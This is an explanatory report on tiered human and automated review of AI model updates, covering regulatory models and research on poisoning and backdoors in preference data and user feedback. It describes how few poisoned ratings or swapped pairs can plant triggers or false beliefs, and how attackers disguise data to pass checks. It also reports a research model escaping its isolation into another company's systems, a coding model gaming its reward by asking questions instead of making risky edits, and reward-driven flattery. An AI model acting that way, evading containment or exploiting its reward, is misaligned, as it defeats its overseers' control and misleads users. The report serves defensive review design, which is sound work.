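# Tiered review of AI model updates: dividing the work between automated poisoning checks and human reviewers

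## What a model update is and why people cannot review them all

In tiered review, the amount and kind of review that a change to an AI model gets depend on the change's suspected risk. Automated checks examine every proposed change, and people examine the ones that look suspicious or could do great harm. Developers need some division of this kind because they can now change a model far faster than anyone can read the material behind each change. There is little direct evidence on complete systems like this, though several companies have published accounts of how they collect feedback, train on it and test the result.

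### Kinds of update

An update is any change that alters how a deployed model behaves. Many updates change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model already trained on a huge body of text and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule called a reward signal grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An update can be a new set of examples, a new reward signal, or a new weighting of existing reward signals. Companies often combine several such changes in one update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within about a year, and often built an update from many small adjustments that it had tested separately.

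Other updates do not change the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and changing one sentence can affect the model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing showed no problem. A broader set of evaluations then found a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the line four days after release. A developer can also change what a model can look up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents in a store and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards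 agency NIST, notes that such a system's knowledge can change without retraining.

### How a rating becomes a change in the model

A feedback-driven update trains a model on users' or raters' judgements of its answers. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic likewise stores the whole conversation behind a rating for up to five years and may train on it. A person trying to poison the model therefore controls the questions as well as the ratings.

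The developer then has to turn ratings into something that training can use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team did this at Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart emoji to an answer. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team assembled a million labelled examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a small model, called a reward model, to predict the chance that an answer would earn a heart. A reward model can grade answers that no user has seen. The team then had a larger model write four answers at a time and trained it on the ones that scored best on a combination of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety.

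Finally, they tested the resulting versions on randomly assigned users. A version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and one that gave them a larger weight received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The version with the larger weight also began ending conversations with phrases like "bye, sending love!", because users had often given hearts to farewells.

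Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do not use a reward model. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For an answer y to a prompt x, define r(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. Training minimises −log σ(β[r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)]), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant that scales the difference. This quantity shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, regardless of why somebody preferred it.

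The code editor company Cursor trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so training favours showing it only when p is above 25%. Changing the −0.25 to −0.5 would raise that threshold to 40%. An engineer can therefore change the model's behaviour by editing one number, and users can change it by accepting different suggestions.

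### Poisoning, backdoors and honest mistakes

Poisoning means deliberately adding data or feedback to a model's training so that the model learns behaviour its developer does not want. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise users would notice the behaviour. A model with a backdoor will also appear ordinary in any test that happens not to include the trigger.

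The trigger can be a whole topic. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment that poisoned one in ten preference pairs to make models volunteer a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up. The models' scores on the accompanying benchmark still improved. The attack only partly succeeded. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answers on nearly all the training pairs but showed that preference much less reliably on new prompts. An attacker also does not need access to the training files. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed on small open models that one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could plant false facts or insecure coding habits without harming general capabilities.

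Those laboratory results do not establish how often anyone attempts this against a commercial product. Companies do receive hostile feedback. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial". They tried filtering out ratings that worked against safety, but saw only marginal improvement. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety score to offset them.

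Many harmful updates involve no attacker. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to conversations that did not use the personality, and many examples of it turned up in the training data for a later model. This habit was harmless, but rewards can also unintentionally teach harmful behavior, as when honest thumbs-up data helped make an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flatter its users.

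A poisoning detector would have found nothing in either case. It looks for signs of manipulation, such as examples that do not fit with the rest or accounts that act together, and here the ratings and rewards were genuine. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design and implementation flaws from their taxonomy of attacks. An organisation that checks its updates only for poisoning therefore needs another safeguard against a large class of harmful updates.

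Some real cases are hard to classify as malicious or honest. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. VentureBeat quoted xAI's explanation that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and had circumvented the review process for such changes. The motive remained unclear. The change involved no training data, so a scan of training data could not have caught it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a log in which a real user responded positively to answers that broke the model's safety rules. That user may not have been thinking about training, but a model trained on the log would learn the same thing as if an attacker had written it.

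### The throughput problem

Jackson and colleagues estimate in their post on Tab that most providers release a new model to users every few months. Cursor updates its models much more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company updates Composer, its model for writing and editing code. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version and distils them into reward signals. It uses these signals to adjust the model's weights, then runs the new version through automated test suites, including its own CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, it deploys the new version.

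The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship an improved Composer that often. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, similarly said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output and ships a new version every few hours.

Jackson and colleagues mention no check before release other than the test suites. They do not mention human approval, though a blog post may not list every step. They also report that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward could not penalise code that the model had not written. Engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

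One release every five hours is about 34 releases a week. Suppose people had to read just one billion tokens of the data behind each one. At three quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 750 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50,000 hours, so finishing within the five-hour cycle would take 10,000 people reading at once. Slower release schedules still leave a lot to review. At one minute per example, a single reviewer would need about 16,700 hours, or more than nine working years, to get through Meta's million examples.

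People could skip the data and examine only the finished model. Spending eight hours on each release would take about 270 hours a week, or seven full-time reviewers. That headcount is affordable, but an eight-hour review does not fit into a five-hour cycle unless several people share the work. Waiting longer would also cause technical problems, because Cursor wants each round of training to use data from the version it is training. Older data make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even a full day of trying out prompts would be unlikely to find a rare trigger.

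If automated checks cleared all but one release in twenty, the same seven people could spend 160 hours on each release that reached them. But no person would examine the releases that the checks cleared.

Cursor's pace is unusual, but frequent training is common. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant, and puts each through offline tests, use by its own staff and live experiments. Bundling several changes into one update also adds to the review work, because changes that look fine separately can interact, and ten small changes form 45 pairs.

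### One batch from collection to release

Suppose a company collects 50,000 thumbs-up ratings on its public chatbot in a week and wants to train on them. It stores each rating with its conversation. It then assigns the update an impact tier, which reflects how much harm the update could do if it were bad, however unlikely that is. Millions of people ask this chatbot about their health and money, so the tier is high.

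Automated checks scan the ratings and produce a suspicion score, an estimate of how likely the update is to be harmful. They find 300 high ratings from newly opened accounts, all for answers that recommend the same obscure investment fund. The company sets those ratings aside, trains a candidate model on the rest and compares its answers with the current version's on a set of test questions, including extra ones about investments. Based on the score, the test results and the tier, the company sends the candidate to a human reviewer, who sees the 300 ratings and a sample of the answers that changed. The reviewer can approve the update, reject it or ask for more tests. If the reviewer approves it, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and watches what happens before releasing it to everyone.

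If the same batch had been in a low tier and had nothing suspicious in its data, it would have been released without human review unless it was selected for a random audit. In a random audit, people fully review updates chosen at random from those that would otherwise go unreviewed.

### How suspicious, and how harmful

The suspicion score and the impact tier answer different questions, and an update can rank high on either one alone.

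| | Could do little harm | Could do great harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks clean** | Ordinary ratings for a model that suggests emoji: release automatically, subject to random audit | Ordinary-looking ratings for a model that answers medical questions: a person approves the update although the checks found nothing |
| **Looks suspicious** | Coordinated ratings for the emoji model: drop the ratings and find out who is behind them | Coordinated ratings for the medical model: stop the update and investigate before any release |

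A company that went by suspicion alone would release the clean-looking update to the medical model. A capable attacker aims for this result by making poisoned data that the checks score as clean. Honest mistakes can also score as clean. The harm that a medical model could do to patients is no smaller when an attacker is skilful, so the company can judge impact without knowing whether there is an attacker.

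Choosing updates by impact alone would also fail, because reviewers would see every routine change to the medical model without knowing which to examine most closely. They would miss the coordinated ratings on the emoji model, whose organisers may be practising for a more valuable target.

Multiplying the probability of harm by its size would merge the two answers into one number, but it would hide what work an update needs. A 50% chance of 2 units of damage and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 units both come to 1. For the likely small harm, somebody should trace where the ratings came from, while for the unlikely large one, somebody should test the model in depth and make sure the company can withdraw it quickly. The product also has the same weakness as the suspicion score, because an attacker can lower it by disguising the data. If the disguise brings the estimated probability down from 0.1% to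 0.01%, the product falls tenfold even though the model is no safer.

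## Deciding which changes a person must approve

An organisation can assign an impact tier before any detector runs, because the tier does not depend on what anyone finds in the data. The engineer who proposes an update already knows who uses the model, which parts of it will change and where the data came from. Assigning the tier first also prevents anyone from citing a clean scan as a reason for lighter review. Tests may still raise the tier if they find something unexpected.

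### What makes an update high-impact

It is more useful to count the people who could suffer serious harm to their health, money, safety or legal rights than to count everyone a bad answer could affect. For example, an assistant that advises 500 nurses on doses can injure patients, while an emoji model can do little more than annoy its 100 million users.

How reversible an update is depends on whether the company can withdraw the new weights and whether it can undo their effects. A company that keeps the old weights on its own servers can restore them in minutes, but it cannot recall weights that it has published for download. Restoring the old version also does not undo what the new one did in the meantime, such as writing code or sending payments. One OpenAI model's habit of mentioning goblins continued in a later model because examples of it had entered the later model's training data.

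Changes to safety behaviour and reward signals should have their own criterion because they can affect more than the behaviour they target. A reward shapes answers on subjects its designers never considered, and Meta's reward for hearts also made its chatbot less helpful. The same criterion should cover changes to the checks themselves, because an update that weakens a safety test also weakens the review of every later update.

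New permissions and tools matter because a model that only writes text needs a person to act on what it writes. Once the model can send emails or run commands itself, a bad answer can take effect without anyone checking it first.

Trust in the source affects how much harm an update could do, as well as how likely harm is. Colleagues can read a one-line prompt edit by a member of staff, but 50,000 ratings from strangers could contain almost anything a rating can express. Even the worst content would do only slight damage in the emoji model, so the source should decide the tier only when an update could already do moderate harm.

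### Three tiers and five updates

The table below turns these criteria into a rule. Its numbers are illustrative, and each organisation would have to set its own.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People who could suffer serious harm** | Practically none | Up to 10,000 | More than 10,000 |
| **Reversibility** | Old version back within an hour, nothing to repair | Old version back within a day, some effects remain | No way to withdraw the update or undo its main effects |
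| **Safety behaviour and rewards** | No safety behaviour to lose, or no plausible effect on it | Retrains a model that has safety behaviour, but leaves safety data and rewards alone | Changes rewards, safety training, safety instructions or the checks |
| **Permissions and tools** | Nothing new | Can read new kinds of data | Can take new kinds of action |
| **Source** | Any | The organisation's own staff | Outsiders, if any other row is in the middle tier |
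| **What people do** | Audit a random share | Receive notice before release and can stop it | Approve the update before release |

An update belongs to the highest tier it gets in any row. If the rows were averaged, a proposer could lower the tier by adding harmless features to offset a dangerous one. An update with a high suspicion score goes to a person, whatever its tier.

| Update | Deciding facts | Tier |
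|---|---|---|
| A week of public ratings for an emoji model | The worst content could do little | Low |
| A line in a coding assistant's system prompt that shortens its answers | Staff can delete the line, but code written meanwhile remains | Middle |
| New drug documents from an outside publisher, for a tool that 400 hospital pharmacists consult | A few thousand patients could come to harm, and outsiders wrote the text | High |
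| 50,000 thumbs-up ratings for a public chatbot | Millions of people ask it about health and money | High |
| Permission for an assistant used by 20 accountants to send payments | The assistant gains a new kind of action, with effects that are hard to undo | High |

In the middle tier, an update still counts as unreviewed if the person notified about it does not respond.

The rule is awkward for developers who release updates often. Cursor's Composer learns from users' sessions and edits their code, so each of its roughly 34 releases a week would fall in the high tier and need a person's approval. Regulators of medical software faced the same problem with less frequent updates.

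### Approving the plan instead of each change

In the United States, the manufacturer of a cleared medical device generally needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". For software that learns from new data, this could mean a new application for every retraining. A 2022 law therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes covered by the plan without applying again.

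In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for three parts in a plan. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. The FDA sets no general numeric trigger, so the manufacturer sets the numbers in its protocol.

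Suppose the maker of software that looks for fractures in X-rays wants to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of images, with no more false alarms than before. The maker can release a version under the plan if it meets both requirements, but not if it finds only 93% of fractures. Nor can it release a version that also looks for tumours, because the plan does not cover that new use.

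A developer like Cursor could use this structure. A person would approve the kinds of user signals, the reward, the tests and the regressions that block a release, and would approve again only when one of those changed. But the approach suits X-ray software better than a general assistant, because X-ray software has one task and a measurable error rate. The approach also depends on the plan's tests, which a backdoored version could pass.

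The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must assess such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification", meaning a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

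The definition of substantial modification has no numeric threshold, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest one for a related question. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold would be a poor way to decide which updates need human review, though it may be sensible for assigning legal duties, because an update can be dangerous without using much computing power. If a model was originally trained on ten trillion tokens, training it on another billion takes roughly one ten-thousandth of the original computing power, and the laboratory attacks described earlier needed far less than a billion tokens.

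### Numeric triggers in bank supervision

European bank supervision, a comparable field, has a more precise scheme. Large banks may use their own statistical models to estimate the risk of their loans. These estimates determine the bank's risk-weighted exposure, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A lower total lets the bank hold less capital, so it has a financial reason to prefer model changes that make its loans look safer.

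Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to banks' credit risk models into three groups. Material changes need the supervisor's permission, other important changes need notice before the bank makes them, and the rest need notice afterwards, at least once a year. The annexes place some kinds of change in the first two groups regardless of size, and numeric thresholds place others there. A change is material if it cuts the bank's total risk-weighted exposure for credit by at least 1.5%, or the exposure covered by the model by at least 15%. A cut of at least 5% in the exposure covered by the model requires prior notice.

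For example, a bank might have €100 billion of risk-weighted exposure, of which one model covers €8 billion. If a change to the model cuts that €8 billion by 16%, the bank's total falls by only 1.28%, but the bank still needs permission because 16% exceeds the 15% trigger. If the change is not on one of the lists, a 6% cut would require prior notice and a 4% cut only later notice. If the model covered €20 billion, an 8% cut would require permission because it would lower the total by 1.6%.

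A bank also may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and when it is unsure of a change's category, it must choose the highest that might apply. These are the terms of the 2014 regulation. The EU's 2024 revision of its capital rules stopped banks from using their own models for operational risk, which the 2014 regulation also covered, and required the European Banking Authority to draft new standards for changes to credit models.

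The numeric triggers apply only to decreases, because a bank has reason to seek them. An AI developer could likewise set triggers only for changes in the direction that worries it, for example by requiring approval for any update that makes the model refuse 5% fewer dangerous requests. It could measure this only after training the candidate, so the initial tier would depend on the kind of change, and numeric triggers could raise it later. A bank's triggers also measure the quantity its supervisor cares about, but no single number does that for a chatbot.

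### How OpenAI's reviews change from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model enters the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards around it. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages in detail.

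During research, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping the model off the internet and monitoring it, because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. The company then lets its staff use the model for real work. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, even though the users are employees, because the model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before taking this step, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work.

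Public release brings more users, including some who want the model to do harm, so OpenAI adds broader safety tests and automated attacks and re-examines the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers. Staff use can itself produce evidence for this review. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026, monitored internal use of a long-running model revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed.

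Review can also begin before training is complete. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not help write the case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

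Some of OpenAI's triggers depend on a model's capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. On August 7, OpenAI decided that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

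OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on staff use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run that used tools. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a research model broke out of its isolation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluation was neither staff use nor training. Wider monitoring might not have prevented the incident, but the incident shows that a serious failure can come from outside the category a company considers most dangerous. An organisation that monitors only its high-risk tier has no way to discover that it has placed risky work in a lower one.

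These reviews apply when a model moves from one stage to the next. A company that copied them would still need a rule for the many updates it makes to a model after release, such as the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

### Two designs that end at a human gate

Two published designs apply the idea to individual updates. Each lets software propose and test a change, but requires a person to approve it.

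*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that investigates failures in the company's computing infrastructure. A language model plans each investigation using stored "skills", which are instructions for particular checks. Updates change these skills and other stored knowledge but not the model's weights. When reviewed investigations repeatedly show the same weakness, the system looks for the smallest change that might fix it. This might be a new skill if a check is missing, or a new workflow if checks run in the wrong order.

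Software first checks that the proposal is well formed, names an owner and requires no forbidden capability. It then runs the old and new versions on the same past incidents, giving each only the information available at the time. The proposal must improve the targeted cases without materially worsening accuracy, speed or tool use. If it passes, the skill's owner reviews the exact change, the evidence for it and any regressions, then decides whether to publish it. The system cannot publish its own proposals, and staff can withdraw an approved version later.

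In more than 100 cycles, the process proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that passed the automated checks and reached them, which could mean that the checks removed most bad proposals or that owners approved too readily. Measured quality was 20–40% higher for skills that went through an update and a second evaluation, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that few incidents followed the changes and that the mix of incidents may have shifted. They say the results do not establish that updates improve future investigations. Replay also cannot reproduce live permissions or timing.

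Meta had about 30 proposals, so it could send each one that passed screening to the owner of the service in question and did not need tiers. The owner also knows the service, which a central reviewer might not. This example applies less to a system with thousands of updates, or to changes to model weights, which a reviewer cannot compare line by line.

The second design is for Tantular Cyber, an open-source tool that looks for security flaws in code. Conventional scanners decide which flaws to report, and a small language model only explains them in Indonesian. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) proposes a procedure for improving that model. Each cycle would start with the change that needs the fewest resources and is easiest to reverse, usually an edit to the prompt. If that wasn't enough, the team would change the information shown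 to the model, then train a small set of additional weights, and only then edit the model's own weights.

Every candidate would have to meet fixed requirements before its quality was considered. It could not leak any planted secrets, do worse overall on the safety checks or change even one byte of the scanners' findings. One party would propose changes, another would run them, and a third would hold the test data. A review board would make the final decision, and no member could be the sole reviewer of their own research.

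Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run this procedure or trained a new model with it, but they have measured a baseline. On 33 invented test cases, the scanners found 43 of 47 flaws and raised eight false alarms. Only 57% of the model's explanations cited code that was in the evidence, compared with 95% for a different model. The team could not reproduce the 57% figure because it had not kept the outputs.

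The tool's structure makes any update to its model less dangerous. A poisoned model could give bad explanations, but it could not hide a flaw, because it does not control what the scanners report. An organisation can sometimes legitimately lower an update's impact tier by similarly limiting what the model controls.

### Fixed rules, judgement and who applies them

Ghifiardi and Rachman tested one part of their approach, a fixed rule for accepting changes to the prompt. A change had to cause no overall loss on any safety check, lose at most one sample on any other check, cause no increase in errors, and make the typical response at least 10% faster. A shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of well-grounded explanations from 56% to 72%, but it made the repair advice worse in 12 samples and better in none, so the team rejected it. About half of the apparent gain was also doubtful, because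 the new prompt had led the model to cite nothing in eight of 80 explanations, and counting those as failures lowered the figure to 65%. Someone who looked mainly at the 72% figure might well have accepted the change.

Rules written in advance are also quick to apply and hard to relax when a deadline approaches. But they are crude. Under the table above, doubling the penalty for a rejected suggestion in Cursor's autocomplete would be a high-tier change, just like adding a new reward for a medical chatbot. With too many such cases, reviewers would spend their time on harmless edits. Rules also fail to cover dangers that nobody foresaw, as the July incident suggests.

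OpenAI combines the two approaches when it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, tests with preset performance levels indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, and the company then makes "a holistic judgment" from all the evidence. It has treated models as over the threshold when it could not rule this out. This resolves doubt in the same direction as the banking rule, but the company can still judge that a model is below the threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, telling reporters that its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". Whether those requirements are adequate therefore depends on how accurately the company assesses the risk.

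For routine updates, it seems safer to make raising a tier easier than lowering it. The rule sets a minimum tier, anyone may raise it, and only a person outside the proposing team may lower it, with a written reason. Tiers would tend to rise over time. If the same kind of harmless edit were repeatedly assigned to the high tier, the organisation could openly change the rule for all such edits, which would be better than granting exceptions one at a time.

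The person who proposes an update usually understands it best, but also wants it released. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, and that executives told them testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. An engineer who has to choose between the "middle" and "high" impact tiers the day before a launch faces the same pressure, though the OpenAI dispute was about security.

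The legal schemes leave the first classification largely to the company. A bank sorts its own model changes, subject to supervision. A device maker decides whether an update fits the plan that the FDA authorised. Under the AI Act, the provider judges whether a modification is substantial and, for most high-risk uses, carries out the new assessment itself. Regulators accept this partly because they could not examine every change. The arrangement works better when they can inspect the records and punish a false classification.

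Independent reviewers are only useful if they can affect the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders may accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had also brought in four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Neither the framework's review process nor these outside assessments could classify 34 releases a week.

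Software could do most of that work. It can detect that an update changes a reward file, requests a new permission or includes data from public accounts, and it can assign the minimum tier without asking the proposer. An independent person would then check a sample of the low-tier classifications. Software can also catch updates that nobody proposed. Partway through Ghifiardi and Rachman's comparison of models, the program running the models automatically replaced two of the model files. No engineer had submitted a change, so no form or approval step would have caught the replacement, but comparing a digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved version would have caught it.

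## Checking the training data and feedback for poisoning

Checking the training data can stop a harmful update before any training begins. Even when a person must approve the update, as with the batch of 50,000 thumbs-up ratings for a public chatbot, the reviewer depends on automated checks to find poisoned examples. In some experiments, a hundred of them were enough to change a model.

### How little poison is enough

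In the largest experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch rather than updating existing ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the results. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not create a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

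Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to an update. They taught the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. A rule that allows up to 0.1% of the data to be poisoned is therefore unsafe, because it would let through 50 poisoned examples in a batch of 50,000 and 1,000 in a batch of a million.

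The 250 documents would have been easy to spot because each contained hundreds of random tokens. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026) is closer to the chatbot example. Hillel and colleagues simulated a user who asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. Before training, when asked to choose between two statements about an invented animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question.

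The false claims rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words, showing up in only 16% of such answers even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned. Insecure code was easier to introduce, and 200 poisoned ratings put a known security flaw into 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than replacing facts it has learned. Most of these results come from KTO, a training method that uses single upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which uses pairs of answers, the effects were much smaller, at about 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

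Honest ratings gave little protection against poisoned ones. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%. The ordinary ratings probably failed to correct the model because they concerned other subjects. One person could have submitted all the poisoned ratings, but the team simulated them and did not try the attack on a commercial product.

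An attacker who can see the whole dataset may need to poison an even smaller share of it. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* with 42,537 preference pairs and three models of about 7 billion weights each. They added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs at random, about 212, had little effect. They then used a model trained on the clean data to find the most influential pairs, and swapped those instead. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers at 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.26 after the random swaps.

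That result took five passes through the data. After two passes, the carefully chosen swaps scored only 2.09. The influential pairs also differed from model to model, so an attacker would need a copy of the target model or a closely related one. An ordinary chatbot user doesn't have such a model or the dataset, but an employee or a data contractor might.

Models also vary widely in how easily they pick up a backdoor. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset so that a trigger would make models mention a chosen brand or political topic. The trigger increased such mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in one model with 14 billion weights, and by less than one point in another with 9 billion. Across the 21 models tested, larger ones were not reliably safer.

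Changing a model's behaviour without a trigger takes far more data. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to swap about 25% of the pairs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a different effect, in which training on bad answers in one field makes a model behave badly in general. This effect appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of 6,000 training examples were bad. A company has a good chance of noticing that a quarter of its data is bad, but a few hundred bad examples are much harder to find, and they may be enough if the attacker targets a subject that honest users seldom raise, such as an obscure investment fund.

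### Records of where the data came from

The easiest check is to confirm where each example came from. A provenance record for a rating would identify the account, the time, the version of the model that wrote the answer and any later edits. The company can also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Software can then reject examples with no known source and files that someone changed after approval. If the company later discovers that an account was malicious, it can find every update that used the account's ratings.

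Poison that arrives through the normal channel passes this check. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* would have a real account, a real conversation with the current model and a real upvote, so every field in the record would be correct.

Many companies could not fill in every field. Fu and colleagues observe that a model's owner usually lacks a full history of its preference data, which come from hired annotators or other companies' models. If a contractor delivers 20,000 examples under a single company name, the developer cannot tell whether one person wrote 5,000 of them. The developer should ask for an identifier for each worker, which the next check also requires.

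### Limits on each contributor

A company can cap how many examples it accepts from each account. If it uses at most three ratings per account in each batch, an attacker who wants to plant 100 ratings in one batch needs 34 accounts instead of one. Because the cap doesn't depend on anyone recognising the poison, it also limits an honest but eccentric user who rates hundreds of answers by a standard that nobody else shares.

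The cap applies to each account, but one person can open many accounts. The cap works better if accounts are hard to create, for example because the company requires a paid subscription or several weeks of ordinary use. The company can also apply a single cap to all accounts that share a device or a payment card. This will sometimes treat a family or a school as one user, but losing a few of their ratings does little damage.

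A strict cap on ratings per contributor discards useful data. The people who rate most often may be experts who use the product all day, and a coding assistant would lose much of what it could learn from them. One compromise is to accept more ratings from contributors whose past ratings passed review, but an attacker can then submit honest ratings for months to earn a higher limit.

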